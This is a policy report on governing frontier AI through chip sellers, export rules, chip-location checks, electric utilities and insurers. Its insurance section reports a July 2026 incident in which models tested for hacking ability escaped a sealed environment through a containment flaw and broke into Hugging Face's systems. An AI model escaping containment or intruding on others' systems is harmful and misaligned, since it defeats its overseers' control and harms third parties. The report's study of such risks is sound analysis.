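After a public scandal, Microsoft refused a government customer some of its services, but it still supplied the ministry with other products, as Amnesty International noted. The refusal also came too late to affect the unit's archive. The unit appears to have moved it out of a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands within days of the article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft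 terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

A frontier developer could copy its weights to another provider just as quickly, but it could not continue training until it found thousands of connected chips that nobody else had reserved.

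## Can chip sellers govern how chips are used after the sale?

Chip sellers have the most influence over buyers before delivery. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's chips at any time, but a developer that has bought its chips keeps them even if the seller later disapproves of it. After delivery, the seller has influence only because the buyer still needs repairs and software updates and hopes to get the next generation of chips. Governments have nonetheless begun to make chip sellers responsible for what happens after delivery, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips.

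### What each company in the chain learns

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers buy and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines, which they sell to data center operators directly or through distributors and resellers, so a chip may have had several owners before it is used.

| Company | What it usually learns | What it can easily miss |
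|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct customers, and the final buyers of large orders | A later resale |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address, sometimes repair requests | Who uses the machines |
| Distributor or reseller | The buyer, the destination and the declared use | That the buyer is a front for someone else |
| Data center operator | Where the chips are, who rents them and how busy they are | Its tenants' own customers |

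None of the sellers normally learns what the chips are being used for. The data center operator comes closest, but it mostly has to infer this from billing and hardware records.

Nvidia now wants neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a report in The Information, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center meant for them falls behind schedule.

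Neoclouds accept such terms because chips are scarce. The shortage also means that a chip seller like Nvidia loses little money by refusing a customer, since it can sell the same chips to the next company on its waiting list. A cloud provider that turns away a big developer, by contrast, may lose billions of dollars in fees. While the shortage lasts, chip sellers should therefore be more willing than cloud providers to drop suspicious customers, provided they notice them.

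### The November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers elsewhere. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. It is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

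The main provision applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules.

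In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a seller that deliberately avoids the facts can count as knowing them. The rule also directs data centers, foreign chip manufacturers and exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

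The rule adds up the compute in "linked" data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among neighboring buildings. Data centers are linked if they are on a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center in Dubai buys chips to serve European customers, and two years later begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold. That change requires a license, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original export. This is the closest the rule comes to governing chips after the sale. But whoever holds the chips at that point must get the license, and the original seller may never learn of the change.

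A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. The rule says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from this provision, subject to monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

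The rule took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days from that date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Some press reports confuse the two dates. For example, Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the whole rule takes effect in 90 days. A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily retrieve chips that are already running in another country, so it threatens to restrict the operator's supply of new ones.

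### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, and a standard rack holds 72 of them. About four such racks reach the threshold.

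At 40 percent use, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little over a year, to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can go about twice as fast on the same chips. Their TPP stays the same, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves.

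The threshold is far too low to single out frontier training. It is less than 1 percent of the capacity at which companies would have had to report a computing cluster under President Biden's 2023 order. It is also stricter than the January 2025 export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally rescinded. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), that rule would have let a single buyer receive chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a license.

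The new rule also covers companies that train no models. Under the earlier inference assumptions, 760 H100s could produce about 1,500 answers a second, or 130 million a day. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot could cross the threshold just by running it.

A low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large training run from small rentals. To rent 20,000 H100s without crossing the threshold, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over at least 27 data centers that do not count as linked. It is unclear whether independent data centers would count as linked if one customer trained a single model across all of them. Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the issues companies should raise before comments close in January.

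The rule applies according to where the customer has its headquarters. A French or American developer can therefore rent 100,000 chips without triggering the main provision, even if it has never tested its model.

### Smuggled chips

Export rules have not kept American chips out of China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are being diverted to China and other unauthorized countries, but says nobody knows how many. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

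The criminal cases have grown quickly. In August 2025 American prosecutors accused two people in California of shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. In December 2025 they announced a case in Texas over exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, but not the company. That case involves about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, many of which allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors say the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. Officials are also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Johnson reports that some of those chips may have reached China, but this is unproven.

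BIS is small for this work. In recent years it has had about a dozen officers abroad to check exports of every kind, and a budget of around $200 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. It therefore relies heavily on sellers to notice front companies. But these companies are set up to look like legitimate customers, and the suspects in the Supermicro case include people who worked for the seller.

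### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Congress and some researchers want chips to report where they are. The method CSET prefers is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

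d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometers.

A chip that replies to a server within one millisecond is within 100 kilometers of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying its secret key to another machine.

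CSET estimates that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same town. A chip that doesn't respond to a check might be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so someone has to investigate in person. CSET concludes that location checks are affordable and would give investigators leads, but that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

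CSET proposes that one body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a certified third party run the servers. Nvidia has such a conflict because it makes money from selling chips that are later smuggled.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no date for the requirement. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It estimates location partly from how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single very large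 cluster.

This is a change of position for Nvidia, which had opposed tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). In March 2026, its trade association called the tracking proposals before Congress "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the proposals, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

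The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal, a statement from the company or an on-site audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so the owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case make the objection hard to dismiss.

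In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also attached two other acts. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet voted on the final defense bill.

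Even perfect location data would not settle the larger question of who is using a chip and for what. A chip that responds promptly to location checks from a licensed building in Kuala Lumpur could be training a model for a company in Beijing, or for a developer anywhere that has not tested its models.

### Meters inside the chip

To govern use, the chip itself would have to measure or limit its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as of April 2026 as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". It rates cloud billing records as currently deployable, along with workload classification where customers cooperate. On-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, is rated "requires R&D" because nobody has built a working prototype.

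Ansari compares three designs for such a meter:

- **Many small locks.** A chip would contain up to 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, and every block would stop its part of the chip when a paid or licensed allowance ran out. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but each one is physically exposed.
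- **One guard.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. It is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations for debugging. Using those counters would be cheapest, but the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

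The designs with an allowance would change the seller's position the most. If a chip stopped working unless someone renewed its license every few months, selling it would be more like renting it out. A regulator could withhold the renewal from a developer that had not submitted its safety tests.

But such features are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. Chips sold before the features are ready would lack them. Ansari also doubts that any design could withstand tampering by a determined state, and recommends hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors instead of hardware meant to prevent it.

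### A license that requires a safety test

Export licenses can already carry conditions on how the buyer behaves. In 2024 BIS offered to approve certain foreign data centers in advance, so that sellers could ship chips to them without a license for each order. Operators might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and the host country had to promise that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires recipients to screen their own customers. It also limits shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires independent testing to confirm the chip's performance before export (Federal Register).

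The conditions so far concern access and security. Security overlaps with developers' conduct, because a well-guarded data center makes a model's weights harder to steal. A license could go further and require the data center to check, as a cloud provider might, that a safety regulator has approved any very large training run before it begins. The chip seller would only have to check the data center's license, and a data center that broke the condition would get no more chips.

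Such a license would miss the most important developers, because most frontier developers are American and a data center in Texas needs no export license. Nvidia also has less leverage over Google than over Google's rivals, because Google designs its own AI chips, although it still depends on outside manufacturers. The condition would not influence Chinese developers under current policy either. Buyers have a reason to meet a condition if doing so gets them the chips, but the November rule aims to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips at all. A Chinese lab would therefore gain nothing by testing its models thoroughly.

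The bargain might still work with developers in other countries. Belfield proposes to extend it through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify countries that regulate frontier AI properly, and only those countries could import the most advanced chips. The parties would first register every chip under a unique number, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips.

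Domestic developers seeking enough chips for a frontier training run would have to notify the government before the run and, eventually, get its approval. To detect unreported runs, an auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is running an undeclared job. The test would not reveal the job's content.

A domestic scheme like this would need a new statute, and a legislature willing to pass one could regulate developers directly. Controlling chips as well would mainly help against a developer that hides from regulators. Belfield also concedes that the approach depends on frontier training still needing huge concentrations of chips. It would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the compute required or if developers could easily train across many sites.

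### Buyers with another source

A country that loses access to American chips has a reason to make its own. Huawei and other Chinese companies already design AI chips, though so far these have been weaker than Nvidia's best and harder to produce in large numbers. The MATCH Act aims to preserve that gap by limiting the chipmaking machines China can buy. In July, Beijing condemned that bill and the other two as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

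While Chinese chips remain weaker, losing access to American ones would probably delay a Chinese lab's next model. A government that wants to keep a rival behind may value that delay highly. But the delay would not make the model safer, and the lab might well cut its testing to catch up.

Each refusal also reduces what the United States can offer later. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 chips it was licensed to sell there. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced products. If Chinese labs learn to manage without American chips, they will be less interested in a future offer of chips in exchange for safety tests.

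Lawful buyers bear some of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face an entirely new layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would promise to install Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped its customers get approval.

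## What can an electric utility see, and what could it make a condition of supply?

An electric utility learns little about what its customers compute and has few legal grounds for refusing them, which limits its usefulness as a chokepoint. Developers do depend on it, because they can keep using their chips without the seller's help but not without electricity, and the local utility is usually a monopoly.

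### What the utility learns, and when

The developer of a large data center has to apply for power long before the site opens. The application gives the site's location, how many megawatts (MW) it will need, and when. The utility or the regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network for many utilities, then studies whether the lines can carry the load. New lines can take years to build, so a utility often learns about a large site well before any chips arrive.

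But many applications are for projects that never get built, because companies file speculative requests or ask for power in several places for a single project. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, worried in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM does too little to deter such requests. PJM runs the grid in much of the region from Illinois to New Jersey, and expects peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for almost all of the growth. An AI regulator that followed up every application would waste much of its time on sites that are never built.

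Once a site has power, the utility's billing meters typically record its use every 15 minutes or every hour, and grid control systems take readings every few seconds. FERC was concerned that PJM's rules do not require hourly forecasts and live readings for large customers, or equipment fast enough to track sudden changes in their demand.

The utility's customer is the data center operator, who may not be the AI developer. If a cloud provider serves forty companies from one building, the utility's meter shows only the building's total electricity use.

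### Why training makes demand swing

The thousands of chips training a model compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again at nearly the same time. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power equipment for data centers, reports that an H100's power use falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses. At 700 watts per chip, excluding cooling, a job on 50,000 chips might therefore draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

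Demand can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second within the slower cycle, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Ordinary utility meters would miss the fastest of these fluctuations, because capturing them requires more than 60 readings a second.

The same study suggests that inference may produce smaller swings because it can run on smaller groups of synchronized servers. A large, regular swing is therefore fairly good evidence of training, but a steady load is much weaker evidence of inference because the operator may have smoothed out the swings from training.

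Power readings can sometimes show that distant sites are working on the same job. If a developer splits one job among several campuses, their power use rises and falls together, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). (SCADA is the system that collects a grid operator's readings.) A grid operator that served all the campuses might notice this pattern, whereas separate cloud providers would each have records of only their own part of the job. The method would work less well with newer training techniques in which sites rarely exchange results, and it would not work at all if no single operator had readings from more than one campus.

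Researchers do not yet agree on what the pattern looks like. The SCADA study describes a brief spike in power when the chips synchronize, while *EasyRider* describes a steep drop. *Forced Oscillations* notes a lack of real-world data on how data centers' demand fluctuates. In April 2026 Ansari found no published estimate of how often a power-based test would mistake other work for AI training. Like AI training, climate simulations and financial modeling can keep a large computing site busy for weeks. Ansari therefore rates power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection.

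Someone trying to hide a training run would make the test even less reliable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one country might check another's data centers, and expect that power use alone would probably not be enough to classify the work. They are more hopeful about inspectors who, unlike a utility, can see the code for a while and so learn what each kind of job looks like on that hardware.

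### Batteries that hide the pattern

Utilities want these swings gone because supply and demand on a grid must always balance. *EasyRider*'s prototype, installed in the server rack, spreads a sudden change in demand over 30 seconds or more. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes smoothing demand with energy storage, and describes possible connection rules that would limit the size and frequency of a data center's swings. FERC has asked PJM why its rules don't limit how fast a large customer's demand may rise or fall.

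Such rules would remove much of the evidence of training. A data center that complied would appear to draw steady power from the grid whether it was training a model or answering questions. An AI regulator could ask for readings from the data center's side of the batteries, but those would come from the operator instead of the utility. The operator could provide better evidence anyway, such as the chip counters and network traffic that cloud providers already monitor.

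A sudden drop in demand does not necessarily reveal a training run either. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together. The paper calls the load voltage-sensitive, meaning the equipment disconnected because of conditions on the grid. The event showed how much computing depended on the same local network, but not what the computers were doing.

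### From megawatt-hours to FLOP

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included. The site draws

20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28 MW,

and over 90 days it uses

28 MW × 24 hours × 90 ≈ 60,000 megawatt-hours, or 60 gigawatt-hours.

The utility can measure that total accurately. To convert it into FLOP, the utility would also have to know the type of chip, the precision of the arithmetic and how fully the developer used the chips. The table shows how much computation the same electricity could have powered, assuming one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips accounts for 2 kilowatts.

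| What ran on 60 gigawatt-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 20 percent use | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 20,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent use | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 14,000 Blackwell chips, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent use | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 14,000 Blackwell chips, 8-bit numbers, 60 percent use | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Any chips, answering users' requests | None |

The training estimates differ by a factor of ten, and California's threshold of 10^26 is in the middle of that range. Like a cloud provider's compute accounting, the total does not show whether the work went into one model or several. The electricity bill could still expose a grossly false claim. For example, a developer that claimed to have trained nothing larger than 10^24 FLOP would have to explain what else it used 60 gigawatt-hours for.

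The 28 MW site may be too small for the rules utilities are now writing. FERC suggested that PJM define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and without its own power plant alongside. The Energy Department's October 2025 proposal could cover the site because its threshold would be 20 MW, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case.

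A 50 MW threshold could miss a training run that crosses California's line of 10^26 FLOP. About 32,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach that line in 90 days while drawing 45 MW. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip site that might join a distributed run. With H100s, such a site would need only 7 MW.

Most frontier developers have no reason to stay that small. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts AI training campuses at 300 to 10,000 MW. A campus that used 300 MW for H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Its utility would know the campus existed, but would have trouble distinguishing one training run from the campus's other electricity use.

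### Conditions a utility can already impose

American utilities have a duty to serve customers without undue discrimination, but they may treat customers differently for reasons related to the service. A utility can require a data center to pay for a new substation it needs, for example, or to install equipment that controls swings in its demand.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones within 60 days. The orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. The conditions that FERC raised with PJM fall into a few groups:

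- **Disclosure:** details of the load, and any similar requests pending for the same customer.
- **Payment:** fees and financial commitments from applicants, and agreements that make those who serve large loads bear the cost of upgrades.
- **Monitoring:** forecasts, live readings and fast meters.
- **Control:** limits on sudden changes in demand, and equipment that lets PJM disconnect the site remotely to keep the grid reliable.

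An AI regulator could make some use of the disclosures, although FERC designed them for grid planning. PJM would publish only the total demand from proposed large customers in each area and the upgrades they need. A law could give the AI regulator confidential access to the applications themselves. The regulator would then have an early list of large sites to ask about, without requiring the utility to judge customers' work.

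Most of Texas has a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), where the state regulates wholesale power sales that FERC would oversee elsewhere. A national scheme that relied only on FERC's grid operators would therefore leave out much of a state important to AI developers. In March 2026 ERCOT proposed its own disclosure rule for similar requests, according to FERC's order.

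Even conditions about reliability have faced legal and political obstacles. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM lacked ways to manage the growth in demand but opposed "rationing" connections, RTO Insider reported.

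PJM then proposed to cut supply, when power ran short, to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, objecting that the terms for these cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

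Curtailment would be a mild penalty. Developers regularly save a half-trained model so that they can resume after a fault, and a few hours without power would delay training by little more than that.

### Could a utility commission require a safety test?

FERC describes itself as "a creature of statute" that can regulate only what Congress has told it to regulate. It oversees the transmission and wholesale sale of electricity. States regulate retail sales and decide where a data center may be built, usually through separate agencies. Nothing in FERC's order suggests that FERC could make a grid connection depend on how a customer tests software.

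*NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) supports the same conclusion. Civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid racial discrimination in hiring by the power companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the agency could consider discrimination only so far as it affected the companies' rates, because its duty to serve the public interest did not extend to every worthy public goal. An AI safety rule would be even further from FERC's work, since it would govern the conduct of utilities' customers rather than of the utilities themselves.

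State utility commissions operate under different statutes, so their powers could vary, but their usual concerns are price, reliability and adequate service. A commission could probably require a data center to limit swings in its power use, or to pay for a power line that would be useless if the developer left. It would need much clearer legal authority to refuse power because an AI model had not passed a test for biological weapons risks.

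A legislature could forbid utilities to connect a large AI site without a certificate from an AI regulator, or require them to cut off a site the regulator names, as the 1961 gambling law does with telephone lines. The utility would only have to check a certificate or obey an order.

Such an order would put real pressure on a developer with one dedicated campus, but at a shared data center it would also cut off lawful tenants while the offending developer moved elsewhere. Requiring a certificate before connection would avoid that problem, but the utility might check the certificate years before the developer designed the model that caused concern. Regulated utilities also usually earn a return on the lines and plants they build for new customers, so they have little reason to look for grounds to refuse them.

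### Stopping construction until Congress acts

The boldest proposal to link AI safety to physical infrastructure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), bypasses utilities. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version followed on June 24 and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

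The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws under which the federal government "shall review and approve artificial intelligence products before those products are released". Those laws would also have to share AI's economic gains with workers, prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject new data centers. One of the laws would have to state explicitly that it ends the moratorium.

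The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack. The 28 MW example would almost certainly qualify. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium would put pressure on the whole industry but would not reward any one developer for good conduct. Even a company that tested its models thoroughly could not build new data centers, and a careless one could keep training in those it already had. The companies with the most existing capacity would suffer least at first. The moratorium might still push developers to support a safety law, though they would also have to accept its terms on jobs, wealth and energy.

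The bill had not passed by early December. House Democrats renewed the call for it on November 17, after their party won control of both chambers in the midterms, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and the Trump administration wants more data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium. However, the bill he introduced in February with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal is about electricity costs.

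State proposals have mostly concerned power, water and land. By June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium on data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Maine's legislature passed one that would have covered data centers of at least 20 MW and lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay, which had lost its paper mill (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026)).

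On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order told the state's environmental agency to pause its review of incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more, for up to a year, while another agency studies their effects (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). New York had few large data centers at the time (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026). The legislature had passed a more binding bill with a lower size threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *New York Becomes First State to Impose Data Center Moratorium*). The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

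A developer turned away by New York can build in another state. Even a national halt would leave it free to rent computing abroad.

### Bringing your own power plant

A developer that cannot get enough power from a utility, or does not want to wait, can generate its own. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024 because the grid could not supply enough power in time. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of up to 247 MW. That would run about 176,000 H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

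Other companies have tried to build beside an existing power plant. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and planned to draw up to 960 MW directly from the plant. That November, FERC rejected an agreement to expand the direct supply. In 2025 the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW, eventually over the grid.

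Most operators of such sites still want the grid as a backup. Under two of the options FERC has given PJM, a data center beside a power plant must have a separate meter and equipment that limits how much power it draws from the grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The grid operator can therefore still monitor the site and has some leverage over it, but only if the site connects to the grid.

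Concern about household electricity bills may push more developers to use their own power sources. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require data centers to do so. It would also make them disclose their current and future utility use, but a utility cannot threaten to cut off a site it does not supply.

Leaving the grid is slow and expensive, and a data center that does so can still be detected. Gas turbines are in short supply and usually need a pipeline and an air pollution permit. The gas company and the permit office would therefore know about a large site that the electric utility did not serve, though they would know even less than a utility would about what it was computing. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data center by its heat.

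## Can insurers make frontier developers safer?

An insurer can ask about things that a utility or chip seller never sees, such as how a developer tests its models and guards its weights. If the answers are poor, the insurer can charge more or refuse to sell a policy. But a developer can keep training without insurance, which it can't do without chips or electricity. The threat of refusal is therefore weak unless something else forces the developer to buy insurance.

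### How an insurer influences a customer

An accident in July 2026 illustrates what an insurer could do. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with the models' safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the containment software, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

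Before covering such accidents, an insurer could ask how the developer isolates its models, or hire experts to try to break out of the test environment. It could require a particular safeguard as a condition of cover, such as an outside inspection before each test, and charge less to developers with better containment. It could also make the developer pay the first part of any loss. During the policy, it could audit the developer, and after an accident it could refuse to pay if the developer had broken the policy's terms.

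Insurers in other industries already use these tools. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) mentions cyber insurers that require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants, and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

But insurance can also make customers less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million, and could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year on better containment. Without insurance, the spending is worthwhile because it saves an expected

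1% × $500 million = $5 million.

If the developer is fully insured at a fixed premium, the same spending saves it nothing. The spending becomes worthwhile again if the insurer can verify the containment and cuts the premium by $5 million.

The other classic problem is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of the developers seeking cover have a 1 percent chance of the $500 million accident and half have a 3 percent chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. It has to charge each at least $10 million to cover its average expected loss. The careful developers expect to lose only $5 million, so they may decline. If they do, the insurer is left with the careless ones and has to raise its price to $15 million.

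In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures tended to be more interested in cover, which hints at adverse selection. The survey appears in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

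Most corporate insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Many insurers now want the option to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS.

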